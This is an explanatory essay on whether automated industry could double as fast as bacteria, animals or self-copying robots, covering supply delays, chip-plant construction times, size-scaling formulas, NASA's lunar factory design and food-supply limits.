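Delays matter much more once everything else is fast. With a 30-day delay, halving the payback time to 5.2 days shortens the doubling time from 20 days to about 15. Without a delay, it would cut the doubling time in half. Halving the delay instead of the payback time also shortens the doubling time to about 15 days. To double every two weeks, an industry would have to work as hard on its logistics as on its materials.

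Binder estimates short processing times. In the 1,000 km design, energy is spent an average of only 2.4 days before the equipment produces power, and much of that time is the wait for sunrise after workers or robots lay out the panels. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but only about 4% of the energy passes through that step. If the system doubles every 16 days, a week's wait has the same effect as needing about a third more energy for that step, which adds less than 1.5% to the total.

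Moving things between plants could easily take longer than processing them. Most materials in the design are transferred two or three times between the mine and the finished power system, and each time they may have to wait for loading, transport or storage. Binder finds that even with a 12-day delay at every transfer, none of the four versions of the system would take much more than a month to double. Putting the plants side by side, as NASA planned in 1980 for a lunar factory, would remove most of the transport. Binder expects that most of the waits could then fall below a day.

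Today's delivery times exaggerate the problem because they include queues. A customer may wait years for a large power transformer, although a factory needs only about three months to make one. A big ship takes about a year to build but may reach its buyer several years after the order. Binder counts only the building time, which seems right for a steady economy in which every supplier grows at the planned rate. But queues would probably be common in the early years of rapid growth, when planners would often misjudge what they needed.

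### One missing part

The number of parts matters when supply is unreliable. If a machine has 100 parts and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, all of them arrive on time only 37% of the time. Otherwise, one late part may hold up the other 99.

Cells have this problem too, because a ribosome cannot work until all its essential pieces are in place. In *Slowing translation to avoid ribosome population extinction and maintain stable allocation*, Goberman, Roy and Pugatch (2025) estimate that about 10% of the ribosomes in *E. coli* are still being assembled, which corresponds to a delay of about three minutes in a cell that doubles every 20 minutes. They inferred the 10% figure by fitting a model to growth data, and some groups of ribosomal proteins gave estimates of 20% or more.

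Slow-growing cells face a greater danger because they have so few ribosomes that perhaps only one is making a particular essential protein at any moment. A chance interruption could then let old ribosomes break down faster than the cell replaces them. Goberman and colleagues suggest that this is why some bacteria keep more ribosomes than they need and run them slowly. In their simulation of cells that double every 160 minutes, slowing the ribosomes from 22 amino acids a second to 10 made a cell a third as likely to lose all its ribosomes.

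Industrial engineers protect production in similar ways, by allowing extra time, keeping parts in stock or maintaining spare capacity. These tie up resources that could otherwise go into growth. If factories held three days' supply of everything that goes into the solar system, its doubling time would rise from 7.2 days to 9.1. Reliability therefore matters a good deal to a very fast industry, but it would have to be extremely poor to lengthen the doubling time from weeks to a year.

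### Chips as the hard case

A computer chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material, then repeat the cycle. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months. The steps must happen in order because each layer sits on the one below. This long sequence delays every chip, but it doesn't limit a plant's output because the plant can process many thousands of wafers at once.

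If a plant spread a chip's inputs evenly over the three months, the wait would raise their effective cost by about 9% in an economy that doubled once a year. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, the wait would multiply that cost by about 12. In the calculation for known production methods, Binder assumes that advanced AI could cut the three months to one. The wait would then roughly double the cost at the 16-day pace, which an economy could easily bear if chips were a small part of its output.

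Binder's solar power system also needs chips, but simpler ones that switch large currents in the power converters. The plants that make these chips have a breakeven time of 151 days, compared with 16 for an aluminium pot. Making the chips takes only about 1% of the energy that goes directly into the power system, but their plants account for 11% of the energy used to build factories in Binder's formula. Even if these plants took ten times as much energy to build as Binder assumes, the system's doubling time would rise only from 13 days to about 16, not counting any delays.

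Computing also needs little of its own product to expand. Its payback time in Binder's industry tables is about ten days, shorter than that of steel or machine tools. If chips held back a fast-growing economy, the reason would more likely be the time it takes to build chip plants.

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and its first in Japan a year later. Both started volume production in late 2024, so they took between two and a half and almost four years. Suppose that just a thousandth of the solar system's inputs had to go into plants that took two years to build, while everything else was instant. The equation becomes

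λT × (0.999 + 0.001 × exp(730λ)) = 1

With T at 10.4 days, λ is 0.012 a day and the doubling time is 57 days, compared with 7.2 days if there were no chip plants. A system that doubles every 57 days would grow about 7,000-fold in two years, so its builders would have to start work today on chip plants for a system 7,000 times larger than the one they have.

Using fewer chips would help little. If the plants took 1% of the inputs instead of 0.1%, the doubling time would rise only from 57 days to 74. Building faster would help far more. Even at 1%, a building time of 30 days would cut the doubling time to about eight days.

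One of the most important assumptions in Binder's estimate is therefore that most plants take two or three weeks to build. Chip plants now take longer, partly because of permits, waits for equipment and the limits of a human workforce, which an automated industry might avoid. But engineers also spend months adjusting a new plant until most of its chips work, a delay that Binder says even advanced AI could not remove completely. Plants for power switches are simpler and should start up faster, but nobody has built one in three weeks.

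An industry could build spare chip plants before it began to grow quickly. Binder's film would cover the Earth's land after a few months of growth, so the spare plants would not need to last long. But the power supply and the number of switches it needed would grow more than 300-fold in that time. Building enough plants in advance to make that many switches would move most of the delay to the years before the fast growth began.

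A lack of practical knowledge could also slow the first automated plants. In their debate on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks future systems may be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

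Lee's argument is stronger for the first automated plant than for the hundredth. Once an AI system has learned to run one plant, its owner can copy it to the next, where it would only need to learn how the new machines differ. Cells solve the problem more completely, since each new bacterium inherits all its instructions along with working equipment.

The interviewer, Clara Collier, noted that chips depend on thousands of other products, and that companies have less reason to automate obscure suppliers than a leading chip plant. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the suppliers' work without a separate automation project for each one. If that happens, the long list of suppliers would delay the start of an automated economy more than it would slow each later doubling.

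### Robots made from standard parts

Some engineers have tried to give machines something like the cell's short list of building blocks. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) at Columbia University compare their robot parts to amino acids. Each part is a motorised bar called a Truss Link, with a magnet at each end. It weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 centimetres to 43. The magnets turn freely, so bars can join at many angles.

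Under the group's rules for robot metabolism, robots must grow without help from other machinery, except robots made of the same parts, and may receive only energy and more of those parts. In the main experiment, six bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crept off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

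A person steered the robots from a keyboard throughout. The researchers adjusted the course over 37 attempts at folding the pyramid, and first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. They ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape with a tail appeared in 44% of the runs, but the pyramid never did.

In other experiments, a robot dropped a bar with a dead battery and replaced it with one it found. A finished pyramid also helped loose bars form another pyramid by lifting them from above, which worked in three of the last ten attempts. This is copying in a limited sense, because one robot helps to produce another of nearly the same kind. But the robots could not make the motors, batteries, magnets and electronics in each bar, which the researchers bought for more than $200.

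Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used standard lattice blocks for larger structures, with a method described in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025). In an earlier MIT paper, *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues proposed robots made of the same kind of blocks as the structures they build. Such a robot could assemble another robot, or a bigger one, when a job needed more workers. Gershenfeld said at the time that a fully autonomous version was years away. As at Columbia, the blocks and motors would come from ordinary factories.

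Standard parts could still reduce waiting. If a factory uses 100 kinds of part, it needs a reserve of each in case demand rises unexpectedly. If one standard part could replace them all, and demand for each use varied independently, a total reserve about a tenth as large would give the same protection. Robots could also take parts from broken or idle machines, much as cells reuse amino acids.

A part suited to many jobs is rarely the best for any of them. A frame made of Truss Links would carry motors and batteries even where nothing needed to move. Larger structures would also be heavier without a proportionally stronger grip at the joints. Wyder and colleagues report that joints connecting more than four bars are more likely to fail.

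Easier assembly would save little time because robot manufacturing is such a small part of Binder's fastest-growing economy. Amino acids are much more useful to a cell than Truss Links are to a robot, because a cell can build nearly all its machinery from amino acids, including the enzymes that make more of them. For Truss Links to be as useful, robots made of them would have to smelt metal, wind motors and manufacture chips.

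## Do small size and ready-made food explain biology's speed?

A bacterium in broth has two advantages over a factory that are unrelated to whether they are made of soft or hard matter. It weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and its food contains amino acids and vitamins that other organisms have already made. Perhaps hard machines could copy themselves just as fast if they were equally small or were given ready-made parts.

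### How copying time rises with mass

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators. The heaviest weighs almost 10²⁰ times as much as the lightest. The line through their data is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator 16 times as heavy as another takes only twice as long to copy itself, but over such a wide range of masses the effect becomes very large. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so for a bacterium

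t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × 10^(−3.75) = 3,165 seconds, or about 53 minutes

For a replicator of 100 tonnes, or 10⁵ kilograms,

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × 10^(1.25) = 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10 years

The second time is 100,000 times as long as the first, so size alone could account for the whole 60,000-fold gap between *Vibrio natriegens* and an automated American industry. Machines even look fast for their size by this formula, because a 1980 NASA study proposed a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself in one year.

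### Why small things copy faster

The fourth root comes from how animals use energy. An animal 16 times as heavy as another typically uses only about eight times as much energy. But it must build 16 times as much tissue for each copy, so copying takes twice as long.

Larger bodies use less energy per kilogram partly because everything inside them has further to travel. The biophysicist Chris Kempes told the podcast host Sean Carroll that the contents of a bacterium mostly drift and interact without a transport system. This works only over tiny distances, because drifting ten times as far takes 100 times as long. A protein that takes a tenth of a second to drift across a cell a thousandth of a millimetre wide would take 28 hours to drift one millimetre.

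Large bodies also have less surface for their mass. A sphere ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, so each gram has a tenth as much surface for taking in food and shedding heat. Animals and plants recover part of this loss with branching vessels that reach every tissue. Kempes points out that plants and mammals evolved such vessels separately, with much the same branching pattern.

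Factories don't depend on blood vessels, but distance affects them too, as it does Drexler's molecular arms. If its parts move at the same speed, a machine ten times as long takes ten times as long over each movement and weighs 1,000 times as much, so copying time should rise with the cube root of mass. That assumes the larger machine has no more arms than the smaller one. In the simple model of *Architectural Considerations*, a machine's copying time depends on how many assembly steps a copy needs, how fast each arm works and how many arms there are:

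copying time = steps / (steps per second for each arm × number of arms)

A machine with twice as many parts and twice as many arms takes no longer to copy itself. A large factory can avoid most of the slowdown that comes with size by containing many small machines instead of a few huge ones.

### Why the formula is only a rough guide

Freitas and Merkle used the length of pregnancy for mammals, the time to first flowering for trees and the time between divisions for bacteria. Of these, only the bacterial figure is also a doubling time. A blue whale weighs about as much as the lunar factory would and is pregnant for just under a year, a tenth of the time the formula gives. But a newborn calf weighs only two or three tonnes and needs years to mature, so even a fast-recovering population of blue whales takes nine or ten years to double.

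Some large animals multiply much faster. A 200-kilogram sow can have her first litter at 12 months and another every five months, with about 12 piglets in each. If half the piglets are female and none die, the growth rate λ per month satisfies

6 × exp(−12λ) / (1 − exp(−5λ)) = 1

which gives λ = 0.19 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a quarter of the piglets died, it would be about four months. For a replicator of 200 kilograms, the formula gives more than two years.

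Small size doesn't guarantee speed either. *Pelagibacter*, an ocean bacterium much smaller than *E. coli*, takes more than a day to double. *V. natriegens* is no smaller than *E. coli* but doubles about twice as fast. Brückner and colleagues report that it has at least 13 sets of ribosomal RNA genes, compared with seven in *E. coli*. The extra sets presumably let it make more ribosomes.

Most of the artificial replicators exist only on paper, so their copying times are proposals or estimates. The table compares some of these times with the formula. Auxons are small solar-powered machines that the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed in 1995. Solid printers build objects layer by layer.

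| Design | Mass | Proposed or estimated copying time | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 1.2 years |
| Solid printer | 200 to 500 kg | 1 to 3 months | 2.1 to 2.7 years |
| Lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe the auxons, the lunar factory and the probe as close to the line. A factor of ten, which looks small on a chart that covers so many sizes, is the difference between a factory that doubles every year and one that doubles every decade.

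### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the lunar design, a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into paving. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements, workshops would turn them into parts, and a roof of solar cells would power everything.

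The team chose the figures of 100 tonnes and one year before working out the details. Four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that mass, and some of the equipment could not be made much smaller. For example, the smallest practical plant for dissolving minerals in acid weighs about a tonne, and the factory needs two.

The team then estimated that making 100 tonnes of factory in a working year would take between 63 and 146 tonnes of equipment and between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. Since 100 tonnes lies within the equipment range, the one-year figure is at least possible. At the nominal 1.7 megawatts, the factory would have about 540 megajoules for each kilogram it built, seven times what producers now use to make a kilogram of aluminium.

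At the upper end of the range, the factory would need 11.5 megawatts. If the 22-tonne solar roof was meant to supply 1.7 megawatts, this factory would need a roof of about 150 tonnes. The whole factory would then weigh more than 270 tonnes, and at 100 tonnes a year it would take almost three working years to copy itself. In the team's growth table, one working year takes two calendar years, presumably because there is no solar power during the Moon's two-week nights.

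*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the design also allows only seven tonnes for its computer-chip plant. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips now weighs more than the whole seed. Simpler chips need less equipment, but the lunar factory is still weak evidence that 100 tonnes of machinery could copy itself in a year.

### An economy has no single mass

It is also unclear which mass the formula should use for an industry. Everything people have built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, which would give a copying time of more than 3,000 years. For a 100-kilogram robot in the same economy, the formula would give less than two years.

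Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish replication, in which a machine makes a complete copy of itself, from growth, in which it adds to its own mass. An economy grows, so a new steelworks can start producing before a second economy is complete. Binder's calculation therefore doesn't include a unit mass, and doubling every plant in the country takes as long as doubling a tenth of them.

Some organisms spread in a similar way. Water hyacinth, a floating weed, buds off new plants on short runners. A mat can weigh thousands of tonnes and still double in one to two weeks, because each plant collects its own light and nutrients.

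Crowding eventually slows this kind of growth. Freitas and Gilbreath cite a geometrical argument that identical factories packed side by side on flat ground could double for only a few generations. After that, most would be surrounded by others, and only those at the edge would have room to build. The total would then grow in proportion to the square of time instead of exponentially. Roads and pipes could delay this by carrying materials in and new equipment out.

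Size would matter more for starting an industry from a small seed. The seed has to include at least one of every necessary machine, and Freitas and Gilbreath say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set could be.

### What rich food saves

A bacterium growing in rich broth doesn't have to make many of the molecules it needs. The broth is usually made of digested protein and yeast extract, which supply amino acids, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA. A minimal medium contains only one simple food, such as sugar, and dissolved salts, so the cell has to make everything else. A microbe that lives on carbon dioxide also has to make its own sugar.

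Measurements of the same species on different foods show how much each step slows growth. *E. coli* takes about three times as long to double in a minimal medium as in rich broth. According to *Purple Phototrophic Bacteria as a Novel Platform for Coenzyme Q10 Production*, the purple bacterium *Rhodospirillum rubrum* doubles about half as fast on carbon dioxide and hydrogen as it does on organic food in the light.

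| Microbe | Food | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | 17 to 18 minutes | Irwin and colleagues |
| *E. coli* | Minimal medium | 51 to 54 minutes | Irwin and colleagues |
| *R. rubrum* | Organic food and light | About 12 hours | *Purple Phototrophic Bacteria as a Novel Platform for Coenzyme Q10 Production* |
| *R. rubrum* | Carbon dioxide and hydrogen | About 25 hours | *Purple Phototrophic Bacteria as a Novel Platform for Coenzyme Q10 Production* |
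| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 | Carbon dioxide and strong light | 1.9 hours | *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* |

Rich food can also shorten the delay before growth begins. *Evaluation of Vibrio natriegens as a fast-growing alternative host for plasmid DNA* compares the bacterium's growth in four rich media and one made only of defined chemicals. In the defined medium, it hardly grew for the first four or five hours, but after eight hours it had produced 4.5 grams of dry cells per litre, not far below the 5.4 grams it reached in six hours in the best rich medium.

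Biologists have also adapted *E. coli* to use carbon dioxide. *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Microorganisms* describes an early attempt in which researchers gave it genes for making sugar from the gas and let it evolve for about two months. The resulting strain still needed an organic acid for energy and doubled in about six hours. *Conversion of Escherichia coli to Generate All Biomass Carbon from CO2* (Gleizer, Ben-Nissan and colleagues, 2019) reports a further advance, a strain that took all its carbon from carbon dioxide and its energy from formate, a simple compound that can be made using electricity.

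Ben Nissan, Milshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Autotrophic growth of Escherichia coli is achieved by a small number of genetic changes*, found that the switch to autotrophic growth needs surprisingly little redesign, but the growth was slow. Su, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Solar-Powered Growth of Autotrophic Escherichia coli Using Photoelectrochemistry*, had to evolve a faster strain before feeding such bacteria formate from an artificial leaf.

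These bacteria have had only months or years to adapt to simple food, so it probably slows them more than it would slow well-adapted bacteria. Cyanobacteria have had billions of years to adapt. One of them, *Synechococcus*, takes six or seven times as long to double as *E. coli* does in broth, and 12 times as long as *V. natriegens*. Its speed depends on air with about 70 times the normal amount of carbon dioxide, so some of its food is still unusually easy to get.

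### Growing food for flies and rats

Forethought's estimates of a day for fruit flies and six weeks for rats leave out the organisms these animals eat. If the animals kept multiplying, their food supply would have to multiply too.

Suppose flies feed on duckweed that doubles every 29 hours, and they need ten kilograms of dry duckweed to produce one kilogram of dry fly. If the flies eat half of the new growth, the remaining duckweed doubles every 2.4 days. The flies can double at the same rate if their dry weight is a tenth of the duckweed's. Including the food's growth therefore lengthens the flies' doubling time from one day to 2.4 days. If the duckweed took four days to double, the flies would take eight.

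Rats multiply so slowly that growing their food would hardly delay them. A rat eats roughly 6% of its weight in dry food each day, while the fast-growing duckweed adds more than half its own weight. A stock of duckweed with a dry weight of about a tenth of the rats' weight could feed them and still grow as fast as their population. Rats would not thrive on duckweed alone, but a slower-growing crop would also be enough.

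Duckweed gets its minerals already dissolved in water. A lichen on bare rock gets them from rain, dust and whatever it can dissolve, and the flat, crusty kinds often spread by less than a millimetre a year. At half a millimetre a year, a round patch one centimetre in radius would take about eight years to double its area. Lichens are dry and inactive much of the time, so the rock is only part of the reason they grow slowly. Still, industry also starts from rock, and no organism that does so is known to double in hours.

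### Robots that copy themselves in minutes

A robot can copy itself faster than any bacterium if people supply enough of its parts. In 2002 and 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built a LEGO robot that copied itself in 135 seconds, about a quarter of the time *V. natriegens* needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the robot as having four modules: a controller, two treads and a gripper with sensors. It followed painted lines to each of three loose modules, carried them to the fourth and pushed them into place. Magnets and shaped blocks lined up the joints. Twenty seconds later, the new robot switched itself on and could copy itself too.

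A one-kilogram replicator would take almost seven months to copy itself, according to the size formula. If the LEGO robots had kept copying themselves every 155 seconds, one robot would have become a million in 52 minutes. But someone would have had to make four million modules, with motors and electronics, and put each in its marked position.

Hod Lipson's robots at Cornell University had the same limitation. According to KMUW's *Birds Do It, Bees Do It, Now Robots Do Too* (2005), each was a tower of three plastic cubes with a small computer in every cube. A tower could build another in a couple of minutes, but only if people delivered new cubes to the right place at the right time.

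Viruses are the closest biological equivalent of the LEGO robot. Inside *E. coli*, a virus called T7 can turn one copy of itself into more than 100 in about 20 minutes, doubling about every three minutes. The bacterium supplies the ribosomes, the energy and the raw materials. Because T7 doesn't have to make these itself, it is a poor guide to how fast a whole cell can grow, and the LEGO robot is an equally poor guide to how fast an industry can grow.

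John von Neumann saw this problem when he imagined a machine that copied itself by picking parts out of a "sea" of spares. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, he noted that copying is trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. At the opposite extreme, tracking every atom would make the problem impossibly complicated, and even DNA doesn't specify a body in that much detail.

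### Where to draw the boundary

A fair comparison starts both machines and living things from sunlight, air, water and rock, and counts all the equipment needed to turn these into a finished copy. Leaving out even a few percent of that equipment can change the result. Freitas and Gilbreath use the term "vitamin parts" for light but hard-to-make items, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, that a lunar factory might import from Earth. In the studies they cite, these parts make up 4 to 10% of the mass. A factory that imported them would still make most of its own mass, but in the long run it could multiply no faster than the factories on Earth that made the imported parts.

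By their estimates, a lunar factory could obtain more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of equipment, but getting the rest could take far more soil. To obtain all its materials, a factory built from 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of equipment, and one that used the 84 elements of American industry would have to process almost 3,000. Organisms would also have trouble, because lunar soil is only about 0.01% carbon. Supplying the carbon in one kilogram of human tissue would take nearly two tonnes of soil.

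Industry on Earth also has ready-made food in coal, oil and gas, which store energy that organisms collected millions of years ago. Binder's one-year doubling time relies on these fuels. With today's solar panels and batteries instead, the doubling time would be 1.9 years, about 9,000 times as long as that of *Synechococcus*. The uncorrected gap between *V. natriegens* and industry was 60,000-fold, so accounting for ready-made food on both sides narrows the gap but still leaves a large one.

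Comparing machines with living things of similar size as well removes nearly all the rest of biology's speed advantage. Well-fed pigs are among the fastest breeders that weigh roughly as much as a robot or more. Their numbers double about four times faster than Binder's automated industry, or six times faster if the industry runs on solar power. Growing their food would lengthen their doubling time only a little. People take about 18 years to double and blue whales nine or ten, so both are slower than the industry.

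This shows that bacteria and flies are misleading examples for estimating how fast large machines could multiply. It doesn't show that machines are slow because they are large, since the animals' fourth-root rule comes from blood vessels and body surfaces, while the payback time of a steelworks depends on its output per tonne of equipment, not its total weight. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates that industry might double in as little as four months with known production methods, which is close to the speed of the pigs.
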